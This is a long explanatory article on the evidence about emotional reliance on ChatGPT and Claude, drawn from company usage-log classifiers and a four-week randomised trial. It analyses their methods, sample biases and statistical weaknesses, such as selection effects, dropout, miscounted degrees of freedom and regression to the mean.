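# Emotional reliance on chatbots in usage logs and controlled trials

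## The two kinds of evidence and why they seem to conflict

Emotional reliance on a chatbot means depending on it for emotional needs to a degree that may harm a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Much of the research concerns two general-purpose assistants, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both companies say they did not design their assistants to replace human company, but people still talk to the assistants about break-ups, anxiety and loneliness. More than a billion people now use such tools, so even an uncommon habit could involve a great many people.

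Most of the evidence about emotional reliance on chatbots comes from usage logs and randomised trials. Companies have analysed their logs, which record real conversations with their products. Researchers have run trials in which they randomly assign people to conditions and compare how the groups fare some weeks later.

The results seem to conflict. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports both that emotional engagement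 is rare in real-world use and that extended daily use is associated with worse outcomes.

These figures are hard to compare partly because they have different units. Anthropic's 2.9% is a percentage of all conversations. The percentage of users who have at least one emotional conversation could be much higher, and neither percentage measures how people felt the following month. The trial result compares people with one another and doesn't measure how common emotional conversations are.

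### Emotional use, reliance, loneliness and contact

Public discussion tends to treat four different things as one. The broadest is emotional use. Anthropic counts a conversation as affective when a person engages the chatbot directly for emotional or psychological needs. This includes relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) also uses a smaller unit, the affective cue, which is a sign of emotional engagement within a single message or conversation, such as a pet name from the chatbot or a request for comfort from the user. If someone works on a spreadsheet with ChatGPT for an hour and then tells it that it is a great friend, the conversation contains an affective cue even though the rest of it was about work.

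In a separate analysis of one million Claude conversations, Anthropic found that around 6% sought personal advice, including on health and money, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. That figure and the 2.9% can both be right because the count depends on which kinds of conversation researchers include.

Emotional reliance involves a pattern over time and some harm, or risk of harm, to the rest of a person's life, so emotional content alone doesn't establish it. A woman who asks Claude one evening how to tell her parents about her divorce has had an affective conversation, but she may never have another. A man who chats about football with ChatGPT every night because he cannot face an empty flat may be relying on it heavily, even though almost nothing in the transcript looks emotional.

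The ChatGPT trial gives some reason to doubt that emotional talk is a good measure of dependence. Phang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for time spent, participants assigned to discuss personal topics reported less emotional dependence than those with no set topic, although the difference faded with longer use.

Loneliness is roughly the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, which is different from having little contact with other people. A student in a crowded dormitory can be lonely, while a widower who sees only his daughter, on Sundays, may not be. People can also become less lonely while socializing less, as the average participant in the ChatGPT trial did. A single "wellbeing" score would have hidden that. The distinction matters for chatbots in particular because they might ease loneliness while taking up time that users would otherwise spend with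 friends.

### How companies analyse logs that nobody reads

A company with access to millions of conversations has good reasons not to have its staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Anthropic's analysis tool of the same name, lists user privacy, the distress that some material could cause reviewers, and the volume of conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used language models to read the conversations instead.

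The company draws a sample of conversations. Software gives a language model each transcript, along with a fixed question and a fixed set of permitted answers. A model used this way to sort conversations into categories is called a classifier. The software records the model's answer as a label, and the analysts work with the totals.

The questions are written in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) prints them in full. For one, the model answers yes or no to whether the user mainly wanted a piece of content, such as a cover letter or a business post, rather than a conversation or advice. Another defines each kind of affective conversation, and the model chooses every kind that applies. OpenAI's classifiers target narrower behaviour. In one, the model judges whether the chatbot's message contains a pet name, and in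 another, whether the user is seeking emotional support. It can answer yes, no or unsure. It is also instructed to ignore the text of any fiction the user wants help writing, since a love scene in a novel could otherwise count as affection for the chatbot.

Researchers who ask fixed questions find only what they thought to look for. Clio can also group conversations without preset questions. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. The software converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for summaries with similar meanings, and uses these to group the summaries into clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and a description. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a final model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues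 estimate that the whole process costs \$48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

None of this mathematically guarantees privacy. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are hard to apply to free-text descriptions, so they rely on several layers of protection and on testing. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private data in the final clusters. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries.

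Classifiers can also mislabel conversations. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial transcripts whose topics they already knew, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But emotional motives are probably harder to recognise than topics, and even a small error rate can distort the count of anything rare. Suppose 30,000 conversations in a million are affective, and a classifier finds all of them but also mislabels 1% of the other 970,000 as affective. Those 9,700 false positives would raise the measured share from 3% to almost 4%.

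A log study can describe people only if it links conversations to individual users. OpenAI attached its labels to internal user identifiers, which let the researchers follow the same person across many conversations without keeping the text. Anthropic did not analyze its data by user, and it acknowledges that this makes emotional dependency difficult to study. Even with identifiers, a log contains only what people typed or said to the chatbot, so it does not show whether they called a friend afterwards.

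To learn how users feel, a company has to ask them. OpenAI used a short pop-up survey and linked some of the answers to the labels. The results include only people who chose to respond, who may differ from those who closed the window.

### Factors that researchers assign and factors that people choose

People who use a chatbot in different ways already differed from one another, and collecting more usage logs can't remove that problem. A randomised trial addresses it by assigning people to groups by chance. Recently divorced, naturally sociable and chronically anxious people then appear in every group at about the same rate, as do people with traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the difference can be attributed to what the researcher varied.

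In the ChatGPT trial, researchers assigned each participant to use text, a voice with a reserved manner, or a voice with an engaging manner. They also assigned each participant personal topics, non-personal topics, or no set topic. Comparisons between these groups can support claims about cause.

The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but participants could continue for as long as they liked. Someone's reasons for talking to it for an hour may also explain how they felt at the end. Long conversations might make people lonelier, but lonely people might also have more to say to a chatbot, which researchers call selection. Something else could also cause both. For example, a participant who loses a job in the second week may chat more and feel worse, without either affecting the other.

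The trial therefore contains both strong and weak evidence about cause, and the finding that drew attention, on time spent, is weak evidence. OpenAI itself describes the link with extended daily use as a correlation. Statistical adjustment helps somewhat, since longer use still predicted less contact with others at the end among people who began with the same score. But it cannot account for what happened to people during the trial.

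Usage logs can mislead about the effects of voice because users choose whether to use it. In OpenAI's logs, most of the classifiers for affective cues fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned voice at random, they found no clear sign that it led to more affective cues. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice.

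Selection and a real effect can also operate together. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Its results suggest that loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this use may deepen the loneliness. If so, data on heavy users from a single point in time would reflect both influences in unknown proportions.

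A "heavy user" is someone near the top of the distribution of time spent or messages sent, but the cutoff varies. In its logs, OpenAI counted the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in its newer voice mode on any given day. In the trial, Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time and looked at the top groups. A heavy user in the trial might therefore fall far below the cutoff used in the logs.

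Random assignment also has limits. Participants had to discuss subjects that may have bored them, in a voice they might not have chosen, and Phang and colleagues expect that this reduced emotional use. The ChatGPT trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so its assigned comparisons can show whether voice differs from text, but not whether four weeks of ChatGPT leaves people better or worse off than four weeks without it.

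### The four questionnaires in the ChatGPT trial

Fang and colleagues use "psychosocial effects" to mean scores on four questionnaires. Participants rated the items, and the researchers averaged the ratings on each questionnaire, reversing items where agreement indicated a lower level of what the questionnaire measured.

| Questionnaire | Subject | Range | Higher score means | What participants report |
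|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | Loneliness | 1 to 4 | More loneliness | For example, how often they feel they lack companionship |
| LSNS-6, a short form of the Lubben Social Network Scale | Socialisation with family and friends | 0 to 5 | More contact and support | For example, how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month |
| ADS-9, from the Affective Dependence Scale | Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | More dependence | Matters such as intense longing, lost autonomy and self-deception |
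| PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Problematic use | 1 to 5 | More problematic use | Signs of addiction, such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control |

The socialisation scale is easy to misread because a higher score is better, whereas on the other three scales it is worse. The scales also have different ranges, so a change of 0.3 points covers a tenth of the loneliness scale but only 6% of the socialisation scale. Participants report their socialising in bands rather than as an exact number of people, and the top band, worth five points, covers nine people or more.

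Psychologists developed the dependence questionnaire for attachment between people, and its original criteria include longing for a partner and submission to that partner's wishes. Fang and colleagues used it for attachment to a chatbot. The resulting emotional dependence score reflects how strongly a person feels they need the chatbot and would be distressed without it. This is close to emotional reliance but not identical, because someone can feel a strong need without any visible damage to their friendships or work. The problematic-use scale is closer to a measure of damage because it covers loss of control, but a person who compulsively uses ChatGPT for programming and has no emotional tie to it would also score high.

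All four scores are self-reported, and they omit much of what wellbeing ordinarily means, including depression and life satisfaction. The researchers measured loneliness and socialisation before the trial began, but first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week. Any attachment that formed during that week is therefore part of the baseline and is not counted in the reported change.

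## OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations and heavy voice users

OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects emotional wellbeing grew out of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature the company demonstrated in May 2024. It uses a single model that takes in speech and replies in speech, while the older Standard Voice Mode turned speech into text, gave the text to a language model and read out the answer. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the new voice sighed and paused for breath, and that outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their testing ended. Phang and colleagues suspected that real-time speech would lead to more emotional use than typing, so they focused the usage-log half of their study on Advanced Voice Mode.

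### The 25 classifiers

The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1, to find affective cues. Five apply to a whole conversation and cover broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 look for particular cues. Twelve concern the user's messages, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable or a preference for it over people. Six concern the chatbot's messages, such as a claim to be sentient, and two concern an exchange between user and chatbot, such as agreeing on the title of girlfriend or husband.

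The software runs the broad classifiers first. It checks for a particular cue only if a related broad classifier has returned yes, and otherwise records the cue as absent. Running all 25 classifiers on more than three million conversations would have taken at least 75 million classifications, but the study needed only about 36 million. However, this method can miss cues. For example, if a user makes an affectionate remark after an hour of spreadsheet work and the broad classifiers find nothing relevant in the conversation, the software never checks for affection.

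The results also depend on how the researchers worded each question. For the classifier titled "Expression of Desire", a model is given part of a conversation and labels whether the chatbot's last message expresses a personal wish for something specific to happen. Hoping that the user has a great day doesn't count, and neither do advice or ordinary curiosity. Pleading with the user to keep talking counts, but so does saying that the chatbot wants to help with the user's problem, which is close to stock customer-service language, so a label can mean much less than its title suggests. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, and they treat the totals as describing general patterns, not as precise readings of individual conversations.

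The basic design is also more likely to wrongly flag long conversations, because it runs a classifier on every message and flags the whole conversation if any single message triggers it. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and the errors are independent, a conversation of 10 messages has about a 10% chance of a false label, while one of 100 messages has a 63% chance. People who use ChatGPT most also tend to have longer conversations, so they could look more emotional than they are.

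Phang and colleagues tested a correction. For a conversation with *N* messages, of which *m* triggered the label, they calculated how often a random draw of *K* messages would include at least one of the *m*:

$$1 - \binom{N-m}{K} \Big/ \binom{N}{K}$$

If one message in a 100-message conversation is labelled and 10 messages are drawn, the conversation scores 0.1 instead of 1. When the researchers applied this correction to the trial data, the overall pattern held, but the heaviest users scored relatively lower than before. For the platform logs, the model classified each whole conversation in one query, so errors on separate messages could not accumulate. However, a longer transcript still contains more material that might look emotional, and the correction can't be applied there because it needs a label for every message.

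### How OpenAI chose the users

The log study combined several samples, which overlap in part.

| Sample | Size | Who or what it includes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of text and voice | 398,707 conversations | Text, Standard Voice and Advanced Voice conversations from October and November 2024 | To compare how often labels fire in each mode |
| Main log analysis | Over 3 million conversations | Heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode and a random sample of its users | To compare the two groups |
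| Survey | 4,076 responses | 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from the random sample | To learn how users regard ChatGPT |
| English-speaking heavy users | About 6,000 people | Heavy users with more than 80% of their conversations in English | To see how labels vary between people and over time |
| Survey linked to logs | About 400 people | Survey respondents who met the same English threshold | To compare answers with conversations |

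OpenAI's summary gives nearly 40 million "interactions", which appears to refer to the 36 million classifications. Readers who take "interactions" to mean conversations would overestimate the number of conversations roughly twelvefold.

Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users of Advanced Voice Mode on any day stayed in the heavy-user group until the study ended, up to three months later, no matter how little they used ChatGPT afterwards. The group could therefore include both someone who practised Spanish aloud on a single Saturday and someone who talked to ChatGPT every night for company.

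Both groups were voice users, so neither represents ChatGPT users in general. The main analysis covered only their Advanced Voice conversations, and the classifiers worked from text transcripts, which leave out tone of voice.

### Emotional cues among heavy users

Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did. The rate was more than twice as high for some labels, including those for the chatbot using pet names, expressing desire and making demands on the user. The labels don't show whether users invited this language or the chatbot introduced it. Phang and colleagues did look at Custom Instructions, a setting in which users describe how they want ChatGPT to respond. People who had used the setting triggered the labels about as often as people who had not.

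The group averages hide very large differences between individuals. For each label, Phang and colleagues ranked the roughly 6,000 English-speaking heavy users by the percentage of their conversations that triggered it. On most labels, most users were at or near zero, often below 1%. Only the top tenth triggered the labels regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations. The people at the top for pet names may not be the people at the top for seeking support, so the separate rankings can't be combined to count emotionally reliant users.

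OpenAI's conclusion that emotional engagement is rare is fairly well supported for conversations in English, because the sample leans towards uses where emotion is most common. If most heavy voice users rarely trigger the labels, people who mainly type probably trigger them even less. The classifiers may miss some cues, but they would have to miss a great many for the conclusion to be wrong.

The two groups differed much less in their survey answers than in their logs. OpenAI ran the survey, which had 11 multiple-choice questions, in mid-November 2024. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority in either group held these views. They also expected to be slightly more upset if its voice or personality changed. The random sample reported slightly more casual conversation with ChatGPT. Some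 of the similarity may be due to who answered, because the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode at first worked only on mobile devices. People who talked to ChatGPT on a phone and never opened the website could not have seen the survey.

Among the 400 or so people whose answers Phang and colleagues could link to their conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations labelled as containing affection, requests for support and talk of the chatbot as if it were human. This is evidence that the classifiers detect something users recognise. It is partly circular, however, because the classifier for alleviating loneliness lists calling the chatbot a friend among its indicators, and the one for affectionate language gives "You're a great friend" as an example. The link also does not show whether these people were worse off.

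### Changes over time

To see whether heavy users became more emotional with ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues calculated the daily share of each person's conversations that was labeled as containing a given emotional cue. They then fitted a straight line through those daily shares. They included only people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half of the group. Most of the lines were flat or falling. A small number rose, meaning that a growing share of the person's conversations contained the cue.

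The result gives little support to the idea that heavy voice use usually leads to increasingly emotional conversation, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. People entered the group on an unusually busy day. If emotional conversation is also more common on such days, some decline afterwards is to be expected. The data also miss any attachment that formed before that day, and Phang and colleagues acknowledge that enrolling people this way may bias their observations. The measure also doesn't account for the number of conversations. If a woman goes from two conversations a day to ten, and half are emotional throughout, the measure shows no change even though her emotional conversations have risen from one a day to five.

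The rising group is equally hard to interpret. Someone who has one voice conversation a day can only score 0% or 100% each day, and among thousands of records this uneven, some will rise by chance. Real increases could have many causes, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city. Phang and colleagues say they had too little information about users to tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in their lives explained the change.

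### Missing information about users

ChatGPT did not collect much of the information the researchers would have wanted, including users' gender, previous experience with AI and mental health. Later researchers have filled part of this gap by asking people to donate their chat histories and complete questionnaires. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also answered a standard questionnaire on depressive symptoms. People with at least moderate symptoms had a larger share of their conversations late at night, and 2.2% of their conversations involved loneliness or isolation, compared with 0.8% among the rest.

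These differences fit the idea that people who are already struggling bring more emotional matters to ChatGPT, although the study can't show whether using it changed their symptoms. The differences are also too small to identify individuals. Given one person from each group, the best language-based model would pick the one with more symptoms about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the labels in OpenAI's logs are similarly weak indicators, the company can infer little from a high loneliness score about whether a particular user is unwell.

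The restriction to English is another serious limit. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations collected from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between December 2022 and February 2026, the share of conversations in which users expressed themselves, rather than seeking information or handing over a task, rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. That category is broader than affective conversation, and the participants do paid work online, so the figure doesn't measure how common emotional use is. But it suggests that English conversations from late 2024 may be a poor guide to how people elsewhere use ChatGPT now.

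### Chosen and assigned voice

The three- to tenfold gap between voice and text in the logs does not seem to depend on how lifelike the voice is. The labels appeared slightly more often in Standard Voice Mode than in the more lifelike Advanced Voice Mode, the opposite of what the researchers originally suspected. Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not yet have grown used to the newer Advanced mode.

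In the four-week trial, assigning users to voice did not clearly increase their affective cues, and the chatbot's own messages received the labels more often in text than in either voice condition. Fang and colleagues counted individual messages instead of whole conversations and also found the most emotional content in text, including in what users wrote. They suggest that typing may feel more private than speaking, especially in public.

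Making the voice warmer didn't clearly change users' behaviour either. The researchers instructed the engaging voice to express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. Its messages contained more affective cues than the neutral voice's, but users did not consistently respond with more of their own.

These results support Phang and colleagues' view that the gap in the logs comes largely from selection. If voice itself caused most of the gap, a substantial difference should have appeared when the researchers assigned voice at random.

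Selection may occur between occasions as well as between people. The same person might type when she needs a spreadsheet formula and talk when she wants company. Text logs would then contain a lot of work and voice logs a lot of social conversation, even if everyone used both modes. The comparison can't separate these possibilities because it counts conversations, not people.

The trial doesn't establish how voice affects people who choose to use it. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, many had to discuss assigned topics, and participants averaged only about five minutes a day with the chatbot. People assigned to voice could still type because OpenAI couldn't turn text off, which may have blurred the comparison.

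In later experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them to one at random. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Voice might similarly have little effect on people assigned to it at random and a larger one on people who want a companion. The voice trial makes a large effect on the average user unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the small group whose conversations are most emotional.

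The finding still shifted attention within OpenAI from voice to the amount of use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees said some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and the company adopted the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

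## The four-week ChatGPT trial with 981 people

The trial, which some OpenAI employees considered too small, began with 2,539 recruits. Only 981 (39%) finished, and the results describe those people. Fang and colleagues tested every combination of three modes (text, neutral voice and engaging voice) and three kinds of task (personal, non-personal and open, meaning no set topic). This made nine groups, with about 109 people in each if the split was even.

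The trial paired every mode with every task, so the researchers could use all 981 people to compare modes, with roughly 327 in each, and all of them again to compare tasks. The personal tasks resembled conversations with companion chatbots, while the non-personal ones were closer to ordinary use of an assistant.

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, just above the required minimum of five, or about two and a half hours over the 28 days. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, about 11 per person per day. The average was so close to the minimum that most people probably treated the conversation as a daily task to get through. The heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes a day, about 13 hours in total, so the trial included no one who talked to ChatGPT for several hours a day throughout the month.

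### What dropout does to a randomised comparison

Even with random assignment, dropouts can make the groups differ by the end of the four weeks. If lonely people found the non-personal tasks tedious and quit, while lonely people with personal tasks stayed because they liked having someone to talk to, the personal group would finish lonelier on average even if the topic had no effect on anyone.

When 61% of recruits leave, the people who finish can easily differ from one group to another. Researchers can check whether the finishers in each group had similar scores at the start and adjust for any differences, but they can't do this for traits that nobody measured, such as how much a person enjoys talking about themselves.

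Dropout also affects who the results apply to. People who complete a month of daily tasks and questionnaires may be more conscientious than most, or have more free time. Someone who noticed they were spending most evenings on ChatGPT might have quit out of worry, or been especially keen to stay. Readers can't tell from the final scores which happened more often.

### Results for the assigned groups

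Fang and colleagues compared the assigned groups using a mixed model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same person. Neither the mode nor the type of task had a significant effect on loneliness, socialisation, emotional dependence or problematic use.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, nevertheless gave prominence to several differences between groups. These came from models that also took account of how long people used ChatGPT:

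- Voice looked better than text for loneliness and dependence among people who spent the same amount of time. The advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially for the neutral voice.
- Personal conversations went with slightly more loneliness than open ones, but with less emotional dependence.
- Among people who used ChatGPT for longer, non-personal conversations went with more dependence.

These results don't fit easily with the usual worries that a lifelike voice would be more seductive than text, and that a month of intimate conversation would create more attachment than a month of general knowledge. Daily questions about their own lives might make people more aware of what is missing, which would raise loneliness without creating any attachment to the chatbot. People who consult ChatGPT at length about impersonal matters might come to doubt their own judgement, which could raise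 their dependence scores because the questionnaire covers lost autonomy as well as longing.

But these differences may not be real effects. A later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), no longer presents them as main findings. Its abstract reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions, although the conversations differed between conditions, and emphasizes how much time people chose to spend with the chatbot. Many summaries of the trial still repeat the first abstract's claims about voice and topic, which are tentative at best.

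Some of these differences could be due to chance. Each of the four outcomes has four comparisons, two with text and two with open tasks, which makes 16 tests. A model that lets each difference vary with time spent adds another 16. If nothing had any effect, about one or two of the 32 tests would still be expected to pass the conventional 5% significance threshold.

The trial could also easily have missed small effects, so the lack of significant results doesn't mean there were none. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.) If loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that would be 0.13 points on the scale, or about one step on one of its eight questions. The trial is fairly good evidence against a large average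 difference between voice and text for people who use ChatGPT for about five minutes a day.

### The problem with comparing people at equal time

Matching voice users with text users who spent the same number of minutes on ChatGPT can make the comparison less fair in this randomised trial, because the assigned mode changed how long people used it.

An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose loneliness depends only on the person, not on the mode. Suppose also that lonely people talk to the chatbot for longer than sociable people do, and that voice adds four minutes a day for everyone.

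| Assigned mode | Person | Minutes a day | Loneliness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Sociable | 4 | 1.5 |
| Text | Lonely | 8 | 2.5 |
| Voice | Sociable | 8 | 1.5 |
| Voice | Lonely | 12 | 2.5 |

With equal numbers of each kind of person, both modes have an average loneliness of 2.0, which is correct because neither mode has any effect. But among people who spent eight minutes a day, the text user is lonely and the voice user is sociable, so voice looks a full point better. Adjusting for time spent undoes the random assignment because it compares different kinds of people. If voice had shortened conversations instead, the same adjustment would have made it look worse than text.

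Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which would solve the problem in this example, but not if people talked for longer because of something the questionnaires missed, such as a recent bereavement. The adjustment is even weaker for dependence, which was first measured after a week of use, so adjusting for that score may remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

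Findings about "longer users" have a similar weakness. People who keep talking well past the minimum about an assigned non-personal subject are probably unusual, while people who talk just as long about whatever they like may not be. If the first group turns out to be more dependent, the topic may have had little effect.

Most people speak faster than they type, so ten minutes of voice and ten minutes of text can contain very different amounts of conversation. Matching people on word count instead of time would compare different people and might give a different result.

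Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids these problems. The comparison includes any effect voice has by changing the time people spend. A company deciding whether to offer voice would also need this comparison, since it can't hold its customers' time constant. In this trial, there was no significant difference between the two groups.

### How large the heavy-use result is

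Across all modes and tasks, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended with worse scores on all four questionnaires.

Fang and colleagues standardised daily usage time, so each coefficient (β) is the difference in score associated with one additional standard deviation of use, not one additional minute or hour. They do not report the standard deviation, but the confidence intervals in the appendix imply that it was about 2.7 minutes a day, if each participant counts as one observation.

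| Outcome | Range of scale | β per standard deviation of daily time | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Socialisation | 0 to 5 | −0.05 | 1% |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 1% |

The model predicts that someone who uses ChatGPT for about 8 minutes a day will score 0.10 points higher on emotional dependence than someone who uses it for 5.3 minutes, if the two are alike on everything else in the model. This is slightly less than the change from answering one of the questionnaire's nine items one step higher. For loneliness, the predicted difference is about a quarter of a step on one of eight items, which no one would notice in daily life.

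The predicted differences are larger for the heaviest users. At 27.7 minutes, a person is about eight standard deviations above the average, and a straight line would put their dependence score roughly 0.8 points above an average user's, which would be a substantial difference on a scale from 1 to 5. But this assumes that each additional minute goes with the same increase in dependence. Very few participants were near that level of use, so the estimate is based mostly on people who used ChatGPT far less.

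The researchers may also have miscounted observations. One regression in the first version has 4,896 degrees of freedom, but that number should normally be slightly smaller than the number of independent observations, which here is 981, one per participant. Five rows per participant would make 4,905 rows, and a model with nine coefficients would then have exactly 4,896 degrees of freedom. This suggests that the analysis counted each person five times.

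If the analysis treated five copies of the same person as five people, the coefficients would stay the same, but their standard errors, which measure uncertainty, would be too small by a factor of about 2.2. A coefficient that appeared to be three standard errors from zero, normally a convincing result, would be only about 1.3 away and could easily be due to chance. If the intervals in the appendix also counted everyone five times, the standard deviation would be about six minutes instead of 2.7, and the predicted difference in dependence between the average user and the heaviest would fall from about 0.8 points to about 0.4.

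### Time was a choice

The trial didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so the heavy-use result is only a correlation. Dependence has the largest of the four coefficients, but it is especially plausible that dependence leads to heavy use. The questionnaire measures how much people feel they need the chatbot, and people tend to use something more when they need it. The link between heavy use and loneliness is smaller but more informative, because the loneliness measure doesn't include how much people need the chatbot.

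Cathy Mengying Fang, the study's first author, was wary of people concluding that more use is necessarily harmful, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. To test whether time spent with ChatGPT is itself harmful, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of it. They could ask one group to use it for five minutes a day and another for 30, then compare the full groups, including people who didn't comply. They could also remind a random half of the participants to take breaks. If the reminders reduced use and the people who received them ended up less lonely than the rest, that would be evidence that more use causes loneliness.

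The assigned mode changed how long people used ChatGPT and had no significant effect on the outcomes, but the change in time was probably too small to test whether longer use causes harm. If a mode added one minute a day, and every minute did as much harm as the correlation implies, average dependence would rise by less than 0.04 points, which a trial of this size couldn't reliably detect. A mode might also affect people in ways unrelated to time, and the two effects could cancel out.

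*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the 12-month study that Hedrih described, followed more than 2,000 adults to see which change tends to come first. More social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness later, but only when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, while chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. The order therefore remains unclear, and the answer seems to depend partly on how researchers measure loneliness.

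### Why the least social participants improved

In Fang and colleagues' trial, the participants who socialised least at the start tended to become more social over the four weeks. This seems at first to contradict two of their other results. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09), and longer use went with falling socialisation over the same period (r = −0.217).

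The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Time spent using ChatGPT accounts for about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed. The rest comes from everything else in their lives and from measurement error. Socialising at the start accounts for less than 1% of the variation in time spent, so lonely and sociable people used ChatGPT for nearly the same amount of time.

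The least social participants' scores can rise even if their social lives haven't improved. A questionnaire score reflects a person's usual social life and temporary circumstances, such as a week with flu or a sister away on holiday. Many people with the lowest scores on a given day are having an unusually bad spell, which has often passed when they answer again a month later, so their scores tend to rise towards the average. The highest scores tend to fall for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

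If the average and spread of scores stay the same, the expected second score is

$$E[Y] = \mu + \rho\,(X - \mu)$$

where *X* is the first score, *μ* is the average and *ρ* is the correlation between the first and second scores. Suppose the average socialisation score is 2.4 and *ρ* is 0.8, which would be a fairly stable questionnaire. Someone who starts at 1.0 can expect 2.4 + 0.8 × (1.0 − 2.4), or 1.28. That is a gain of 0.28 points for a person whose social life hasn't changed. Someone who starts at 4.0 can expect to lose 0.32.

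Regression to the mean outweighs the effect that would make the least social participants decline. If starting scores affected later change only through time spent on ChatGPT, the correlation between starting scores and later change would be about −0.09 × −0.217, or 0.02. With the same *ρ* of 0.8, regression to the mean produces a correlation of about −0.32, which is roughly 16 times as strong and in the opposite direction. The three findings are therefore compatible, and the improvement is not evidence that ChatGPT helped isolated people to socialise.

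However, regression to the mean does not explain the link between longer use and falling socialisation. People who used ChatGPT more started with slightly lower socialisation scores on average, so regression to the mean should have raised their scores slightly rather than lowered them. Chatbot use may have replaced time with friends, or people whose plans fell through during the trial may have had more time to talk to ChatGPT.

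### The missing group without a chatbot

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused the small average fall in loneliness. Loneliness may vary with the season, as holidays, the weather and university terms change how often people see one another. If people sign up for studies when they feel particularly lonely, regression to the mean would also reduce the average. Answering questions about their friends might also prompt some participants to call one.

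The same uncertainty applies to the small average fall in socialising. Fang has said that future studies could benefit from a group without a chatbot, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. Other researchers have since run trials that include such a group, including *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) and a large experiment that Fortune (2026) covered.

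The lack of this group matters much less for the other results. A change in the season would affect people assigned to voice or text about equally, so it can't explain a difference between them. It would also affect light and heavy users alike, unless the season mattered more to heavy users, for example because more of them spent the holidays alone.

### What the trial can still support

The trial gives OpenAI little reason to treat voice as the main danger. Personal topics made no large average difference compared with open-ended ones either, which suggests that steering users away from emotional subjects would not alone protect most of them.

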